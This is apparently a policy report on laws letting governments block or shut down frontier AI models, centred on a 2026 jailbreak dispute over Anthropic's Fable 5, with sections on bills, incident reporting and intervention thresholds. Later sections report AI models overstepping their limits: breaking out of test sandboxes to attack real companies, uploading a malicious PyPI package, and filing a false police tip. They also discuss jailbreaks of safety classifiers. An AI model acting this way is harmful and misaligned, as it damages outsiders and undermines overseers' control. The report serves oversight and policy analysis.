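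How a company would stop a breach depends on which duty it had breached. A company that failed to label AI-generated images could simply add the labels. If a developer had no system for managing a powerful model's risks, the ministry could plausibly argue that the model should stay offline until the developer had one. A company could ignore the order at little cost, though, since the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. A large company would probably still comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry.

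Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities require a provider to suspend or withdraw an AI system in response to a serious incident. This power is more useful after harm has occurred than for a jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for a law that would let the government prevent or discourage the release of a frontier model. As Rozenshtein quotes him, the power would apply when a model was found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

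Someone outside both the company and the government would therefore have to examine the model before officials could act on its risks. Amazon examined Fable 5 in June, but Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells the model, and no law specified what its findings had to show.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented proposals Anthropic had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's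 control.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That omission matters less than it seems to, because the department would have to prove the danger to win at all. But a judge who was unsure about the danger would still have to consider the harm of a shutdown, and might well let the model stay available.

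Hashim thinks the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any federal standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The draft does protect developers against arbitrary orders, which was the other half of Amodei's proposal. Anthropic's wish to involve a judge before a shutdown is understandable after the June letter, but the draft requires so much of the department that it weakens the power Amodei had asked for. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism. The company's head of federal affairs promised to rewrite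 the section on state laws.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three major AI bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None was law on 4 December 2026, and any that this Congress does not pass before it ends in January will lapse.

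Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these proposals, in July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

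| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Licensed private evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block one | Commerce Secretary | The new Commerce regulator | Commerce Secretary |
| Approval before release | No | Yes | Testing first, and the Secretary can block the release |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" (July text) | No approval, or a dangerous model | An unacceptably dangerous model |
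| Emergency action | Orders lasting 45 or 90 days (July text) | Power to block dangerous models | Emergency orders almost as soon as the bill becomes law |
| Appeal | Fast hearing, then federal court (July text) | Presumably ordinary court review | Sponsors promise "due process" |
| Stronger state laws | Survive (the July text overrode some) | Survive | Survive |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would need a written finding and would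 last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

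The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses nearly the same thresholds for catastrophe as Anthropic's draft: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. But it defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if nobody expects an attack for years, so a Secretary could argue that any model capable of causing a catastrophe already poses an imminent risk. If Congress wants to limit the power to emergencies, it should include the likely timing of the harm in the definition.

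The bill is less thorough about the regulator. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write nearly all the detailed rules, but the bill creates that office in one line among its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for covered models above 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust the EU threshold itself.

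Under MONITOR, by contrast, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill, like FRONTIER, relies on outside organisations to verify models. If the regulator refused approval, the developer could presumably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies' decisions, unless Congress ruled that out.

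The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gained capabilities. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs described the emergency authority as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without the standards or testing system that the bill relies on to justify such decisions.

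The bills' treatment of state law has changed quickly. FRONTIER grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July FRONTIER bill still barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, noted that it generally let states keep regulating how people deploy and use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill's override of state law and its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

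Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators were still working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, so a developer might satisfy the federal regulator and still face a stricter one in California. States could also act if the federal government were unwilling to, perhaps because it wanted to keep using the model itself.

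### The June case under these laws

The Commission could not have taken these steps in June because its powers had not yet begun. Fable 5 would almost certainly count as a systemic-risk model, however. If Amazon had found the same jailbreak in October and told the AI Office, the office could have asked Anthropic for its safety tests and the details of its classifiers, then tried the jailbreak itself, and the model would probably have stayed online in the meantime.

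Anthropic would have argued, as it did in June, that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The AI Office might have disagreed, but it would have had to explain why in writing before requiring a fix. Anthropic could then have offered to train a new classifier, and the Commission could have made that promise binding. Anthropic did train one in June, so the outcome might have been much the same, but without the 18 days offline.

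If officials had been as alarmed as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was, they could have tried to order the model withdrawn first and hear Anthropic afterwards. They would have had to justify the urgency, and one company's test results would have been a weak basis. The order would have covered only the EU market. Anthropic could probably have complied by blocking European accounts and IP addresses, as OpenAI did in Italy, and Americans would have kept access to the model.

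Under the July FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to make a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's researchers obtained a handful of software flaws and one exploit, which fell short of a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Lutnick could have argued that anyone who found the jailbreak could use it on more important software, and his case would have been much stronger if the NSA had shown that this worked.

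The bill excludes information that is already publicly accessible, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", so Anthropic could not have met this exclusion by arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Anthropic might have done better with another clause, which covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", since anyone could already get such help from GPT-5.5. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the two clauses, but if Anthropic's argument succeeded, each dangerous model on the market would make the next one harder to block.

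The procedure would have helped Anthropic more. Lutnick's letter gave no specifics, but the bill would have required him to state his grounds and the conditions for lifting the order. If he had demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, Anthropic could have argued at a hearing that no developer could meet the condition. The order could also have applied to the model's public deployment without singling out foreigners, so Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working on the fix.

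The July bill might not have shortened the outage, because a provisional order can last 45 days and the controls lasted 18. It also might not have stopped the government from using export controls instead. The bill makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick cited a different danger in his letter, that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and avoid the new procedure.

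### The argument over licensing

OpenAI was calling for licences for powerful models around the time the EU was adding generative AI to its AI law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Since then, most frontier AI laws have focused on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. MONITOR would return to licensing.

Legitimacy is the strongest reason to have some kind of law. Taking a product away from everyone who uses it is a serious use of state power, and in June one department did it by letter under statutes written for other purposes. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to turn frontier models on and off, Congress needs to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Congress could instead wait for the courts to rule on the existing powers, an option in the Congressional Research Service report that MeriTalk described. But Anthropic never challenged the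 export order in court, and a ruling in a customer's lawsuit could settle only whether the existing powers cover AI models, not how dangerous a model must be before the government can shut it down.

A law would also make decisions more predictable. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic could get only informal signals from the government. A licence would have given the company a formal decision to rely on, and customers somewhat more reason to trust that the model would stay available. The licence would need to limit the grounds for revoking it, or a developer could still have its model shut down a few days after launch.

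Requiring approval before release especially suits open-weight models, because a later emergency order would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The July FRONTIER text partly reflects this problem by listing the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that calls for a new risk assessment. But that assessment would not give the regulator the power to block the release.

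The first argument against licensing is that developers release new models every few months, and the regulator would have to keep up with all of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that reviewed an earlier proposal for a release gate, warned that the gate would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to run it. If CAISI had too few staff, it would either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones without testing them properly. The institute also suggested that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, because there are only about five frontier labs. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, as long as Congress funds enough evaluators.

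Private evaluators have a conflict of interest if they depend on the labs for work. FRONTIER tries to control this by licensing them, requiring them to show that they are independent, and revoking their licences if the models they verify turn out not to be safe enough. Fear of losing a licence might make an evaluator too cautious, but that is probably better than evaluators competing to offer the cheapest audit, as Bullock expects under Anthropic's draft. Government evaluators could also grow too close to the companies they work inside, especially if they hoped to be hired there.

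Favouritism is the hardest problem to solve by statute. Both FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act would give the blocking power to the Commerce Secretary, currently Lutnick, who signed the June letter. He would also appoint FRONTIER's Under Secretary. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when it acted in June, and a new law would not remove the suspicion that officials were treating the company more harshly than its rivals.

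Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market until an official approves it, so a hostile official can block it by doing nothing. The developer loses sales while it waits, and may have no decision to challenge in court. An official who uses an emergency order to block a model has to sign a finding, give reasons and defend them. A licensing law could make obstruction by delay harder by setting a deadline after which a model is automatically approved, but that would let dangerous models through whenever the regulator fell behind.

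For hosted models, emergency orders are the better choice in most cases, since the government can still stop a model after release if it turns out to be dangerous. Some people may misuse the model before then, however. That danger is much greater with open weights, so requiring approval before release may be worth the risk of an unfair or slow regulator. None of the three bills bases its main distinction on whether a model is hosted or open-weight. MONITOR would require approval for advanced models in general, while FRONTIER would rely on orders that cannot reach downloaded copies.

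## How developers and governments tell each other about risks

An official who has to justify an emergency order needs evidence, and the developer has most of it at first because it runs the tests and keeps the logs. The government may know things the developer doesn't, such as which foreign intelligence services are trying to obtain the model. The two sides learn about risks through four kinds of message: test results the developer shares before a release, incident reports it files afterwards, warnings from third parties, and notices of concern the government sends to the developer. Some American states now have fairly detailed rules on incident reports, but American law has almost none on notices of concern, the kind of communication that broke down in June.

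### Test results before a release

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the day it deploys such a model. If the company has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Because the report isn't due until the model is released, state officials may learn the results only when the public does. Normally every three months, they also receive a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally.

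The EU can learn about a model earlier, while it is still being trained, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that shows developers how to meet their duties under the Act, also calls for a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards. Developers should send this report to the AI Office by the release date, though one acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to finish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

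In the United States and Britain, developers voluntarily let government institutes test their models before release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, promising it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a similar basis. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute can make a developer hold back a model, but their findings can lead to quick fixes. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

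President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was supposed to make such testing more regular. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Under the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

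For a model like Mythos, which went to selected partners and never to the general public, the 30 days would end when the first partner got access. News reports often say only "30 days before release." If a model goes to partners first and the public later, the government could finish its review months before most people can use it.

The order also does not require the government to tell the developer anything at the end of the 30 days, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic believed it had the government's approval, but officials later denied that it did. A short letter listing what the testers had tried, what they had found and whether they objected would have prevented that dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to codify the review process.

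Anthropic made four commitments of its own on 30 June, the day the controls ended:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them test both.
- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate and notify the government, and share the new safeguards for testing. Officials will also see its threat reports before publication.
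- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks "quickly" matters most, because it covers flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. But the promise is vague, since Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant and "quickly" could mean an hour or two weeks. It also binds only Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reported that at the July hearing on the export controls, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but questioned whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward.

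### Incident reports

Incident reporting has firmer deadlines. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, joining California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the deadline, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives the penalties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the code of practice sets deadlines in days.

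| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
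| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

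Under the EU code, developers should also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. California and New York let developers amend their first report but do not require them to. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

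New York's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than California's and harder to delay. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so it could argue that it did not discover the incident until its internal inquiry finished. In New York, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not reached a conclusion.

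The definition of an incident matters more than either deadline. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) match California's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which both states define by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

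If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would probably not have to tell California until someone was hurt. The EU code would require it to report the theft within five days. The EU also has a much lower threshold for harm, since one death can be enough.

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified as an incident in any of the three places, because these laws mostly cover harm that has already happened and nobody was known to have exploited the weakness it exposed. One reason for this limit is that a regulator would struggle to notice serious jailbreaks if it also received a form for every minor one, and Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models. A duty to report only jailbreaks above a certain severity would avoid this problem, once the industry agrees on how to measure severity.

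### Warnings from third parties

Amazon had no legal duty under these laws to tell anyone what it had found. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a jailbreak that has caused no harm doesn't qualify. In the EU, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel has no deadline and can decide not to send an alert.

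Developers have mostly built their own channels. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a programme for researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common scale that researchers and officials can use to rate how serious a jailbreak is.

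These channels send reports to the developer, which is appropriate for most findings because only the developer can fix the problem. They are less useful to an outsider who thinks the developer is ignoring a problem. An outsider can go to the government instead, as Amazon did. But a cabinet secretary who hears about a jailbreak in conversation learns that an important person is worried, and may not learn how many attempts the jailbreak took or whether an older model would have done the same thing.

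The June executive order created a possible place for such warnings. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, together with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to check reported software flaws and coordinate the release of patches. The order's wording would cover the flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon but not the prompts that got it to look for them, because the clearinghouse deals with vulnerabilities in software that attackers might target, and a jailbreak is a flaw in an AI model's safeguards. Officials could read "software" broadly enough to include both, which would be sensible.

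### What a government's notice should contain

A regulator that wants a model changed needs to tell the developer what is wrong with it. The European Commission must normally give its reasons and wait for a response, but the U.S. Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter without doing either.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 12 questions about the order against Anthropic. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains the full letter. Several of the questions can be used as a checklist for any notice of concern, and the June order falls short on most of them.

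The members asked when any part of the executive branch had first raised concerns about the model with Anthropic, and through what channel. Both sides say officials first raised the jailbreak in the phone calls of 12 June, a few hours before the order. Phone calls are a quick way to warn somebody, but they leave a poor record of the warning, and the two sides still disagree about what officials asked for. Officials could have recorded the warning in a two-paragraph email after the first call, which would have taken perhaps ten minutes.

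The letter also asked for the factual basis of the finding that military-intelligence users might get the models, and for the tests behind it. Lutnick's order had given no such basis. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had still offered no official explanation six days later. A related question was whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same thing, and it was fair to put that to the department before it acted. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. The government may have known of something worse that Fable 5 could do, but if so it has not described it publicly.

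To assess whether Anthropic had a chance to remedy the problem, the members asked whether officials had invited it to pause or fix the model voluntarily, how long it had, and whether it had received the facts it needed. Officials did ask, so the department meets part of this test. But a company is unlikely to be able to repair a classifier in an afternoon, especially if it is unsure which behaviour the government wants it to block.

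Finally, the members wanted to know the criteria for lifting the order and who would decide. The order gave no criteria. More than two weeks later, Anthropic was still finding out whom it had to satisfy. On 29 June, Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to sign off. When Lutnick withdrew the controls the next day, he cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Another developer can learn very little from that statement about how low the risk has to be.

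The members asked for a reply by 26 June. Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that day restoring some access to Mythos 5, but it is unclear whether he ever answered the members in writing. Jeffrey Kessler's testimony at the July hearing answered a few of their questions, including the one about interagency review. According to S&P Global, he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. His reported answers did not cover what the tests had found or the department's criteria for lifting the controls.

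### Evidence the government cannot share

Officials sometimes have a good reason to withhold facts. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a foreign military was using a jailbreak, showing Anthropic the message could reveal how the agency got it. The classified test in the June executive order raises a similar problem. Publishing the questions would reveal to adversaries which hacking skills the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do badly on those particular questions. But a developer that can't see the test can't check in advance whether its model will cross the test's threshold, or show that the testers made a mistake.

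Usually only part of the evidence needs to be secret. To fix a jailbreak, a developer needs the prompts, the model's answers and some idea of what the government fears an attacker could do with them. It does not need to know who else has the prompts or how the government found out about them. Intelligence agencies already write reports with a less sensitive summary that they can pass to people without a clearance, and CAISI could do the same. If some of the evidence a developer needs must stay classified, the developer can employ a few people with security clearances to read it and tell their colleagues what to change, without explaining why.

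Employing staff with security clearances helps a developer fix a problem with its model more than it helps the developer get a fair chance to contest an order. An engineer who thinks the secret evidence is weak can't say so publicly, and the chief executive may have to decide whether to fight the order based on a colleague's opinion, without hearing the reasons for it. A judge or independent reviewer with a clearance could test the evidence instead, though probably not within hours.

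In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order requiring a Chinese-owned company to give up wind-farm projects near a US Navy site. The court held that the company should have been able to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it before losing its property. A court might not treat a temporary licence requirement as seriously as a forced sale, but following the same practice in June would have improved matters while revealing almost nothing secret. Amazon's report came from a private company's tests of a commercial product, so officials could presumably have confirmed to Anthropic that it was the basis for the order, even if they had to keep the NSA's conclusions secret.

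### Reports that come late or play things down

Developers, by contrast, may be tempted to withhold evidence they could share, because an incident can frighten customers and investors. They have had another reason to keep quiet since June, when the government forced the model offline within about a day of hearing about a jailbreak. A developer that finds a similar problem in its own model might reasonably hesitate to report it before a fix is ready.

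Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are a well-documented example of how developers and governments tell each other about risks. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while trying to solve hacking exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

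In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

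Anthropic acted quickly once it began the review on 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so about three months had passed before anybody noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic did not say in the post whether it had told any government.

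Anthropic probably had no duty to tell California about the break-ins, because nobody was injured and the damage was presumably nowhere near $1 billion. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might have applied, depending on how serious the AI Office considered the break-ins and whether the AI Act covered them. In the US, at least, Anthropic appears to have published the information voluntarily.

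Anthropic's first description of the incidents, in July, was still rather lenient toward the model. The company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up. In September, after further analysis, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned, though narrow in scope, and said that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. By then Anthropic had also widened its search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and found a fourth incident. SecurityWeek reported that the model in that incident never reasoned that it was in a simulation and stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

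The change between July and September could mean that Anthropic played things down at first, or that it corrected itself as it learned more. The second explanation seems likelier, since Anthropic published the harsher judgement itself and released the transcript so that others could check it. But an official who had read only the July post would have had a milder picture for about six weeks. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith means that a developer can't be punished for an optimistic first impression. Having outsiders review the same transcripts is better protection. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing such a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

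It took even longer for the police to learn about the false tip. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip had ended up as spam and never reached detectives.

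The usual description of this as a two-month reporting delay combines a failure to notice the tip with a failure to report it promptly. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, Anthropic told the police less than three weeks later, and most of the delay came from not noticing. Every deadline in these laws starts when the developer finds something out, so a stricter deadline would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting, and a company that never checks its logs would never be late.

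Anthropic disclosed the episode on 9 October, along with other cases in which Claude had submitted forms it should not have, exploited basic software flaws or got around limits on access to public data. Some of these cases involved federal, state and local agencies. The company said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it did not name the agencies because some of those affected had asked it not to. It also restricted internet access during its internal tests and said it would report on its models' behaviour more often, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

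In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, which encourages prompt reporting. Under a similar rule for AI, the government could promise developers who report a jailbreak within, say, 48 hours a chance to fix the problem before it orders a shutdown, unless lives are in immediate danger. The promise would not cover incidents the developer hid or should have noticed months earlier. Some companies would use the rule to delay a shutdown, but officials would at least hear about problems they might otherwise never learn of.

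### The Amazon report, hour by hour

Suppose Amazon's researchers had finished writing up their jailbreak of Fable 5 at 9am on Thursday 11 June, and that a working channel had existed. The report could have moved through it like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 9am | Amazon sends the same written report to Anthropic and CAISI. It includes the exact prompts, the model's answers and the number of attempts. |
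| 10am | Anthropic and CAISI confirm receipt, and each names one person in charge. |
| 2pm | Anthropic has repeated the test on Fable 5 and several older models. It sends CAISI the results with a provisional severity rating. |
| 6pm | CAISI has repeated the test itself. It asks the NSA whether the technique also works against harder targets. |
| 9pm | As a stopgap, Anthropic starts diverting requests that resemble the technique to an older model, Opus 4.8. |
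| Friday, 9am | The NSA replies. Anthropic's cleared staff see the classified part, and everyone else on the case gets a written summary. |
| Noon | CAISI sends Anthropic a notice of concern. It describes the behaviour, the evidence, the fix it wants, the deadline and who will decide whether the fix is good enough. |
| Sunday, noon | Anthropic delivers a new classifier, and CAISI and the NSA begin testing it. |
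| Monday, 6pm | CAISI closes the case, asks in writing for specific changes, or refers it to the Commerce Secretary. |

According to a person close to Anthropic, officials first asked to speak to its chief executive around noon on Friday. In this scenario, both sides' engineers would by then have been working from the same report for more than a day. The timetable for the fix is ambitious but not absurd, given how quickly Anthropic's engineers produced a first fix in June. If the government's testers had rejected this fix, as they rejected the first one, Anthropic would have had a list of the remaining problems, and Fable 5 would still have been online while the stopgap inconvenienced some programmers.

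The channel would also have to work when the government finds a serious risk. If the NSA had found on Friday morning that the technique produced working attacks on hospital systems, CAISI could have sent Anthropic the evidence and asked it to suspend the model at once. Anthropic might still have refused because it interpreted the evidence differently. Lutnick could then have issued an order by Friday evening, much as he did in June, and a court or a congressional committee could later have compared his reasons with Anthropic's.

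## How serious a risk must be to justify a shutdown

Before a court could compare Lutnick's reasons with Anthropic's, it would have to decide how dangerous a model must be for the government to shut it down for everyone. In June the two sides disagreed about that threshold as well as about the jailbreak itself. They could have accepted every technical fact in Amazon's report and still reached opposite conclusions, because officials seemed to think any gap in Fable 5's safeguards was serious, while Anthropic thought this one was trivial.

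### Five standards

The June dispute and the bills that followed it involve at least five different standards for intervening.

| Standard | What the government has to show | Did the June jailbreak meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any proven bypass | Someone got the model to do something its safeguards should block | Yes, though one expert denies that it was a bypass |
| Universal jailbreak | One technique unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour | Not on the published evidence |
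| Added danger | The jailbroken model lets attackers do more than other available tools do | Not for the tasks Amazon tried |
| Actual harm | Someone has used the model to cause damage | No confirmed case |
| Imminent catastrophic harm | Mass casualties or enormous damage are likely soon | No |

The standards mostly get harder to meet from top to bottom, but a jailbreak can meet either the second or the third without meeting the other. A universal jailbreak may add no danger if the model is weak. If the model is very capable, even a narrow jailbreak could add a lot of danger, provided the one task it unlocks is harmful enough.

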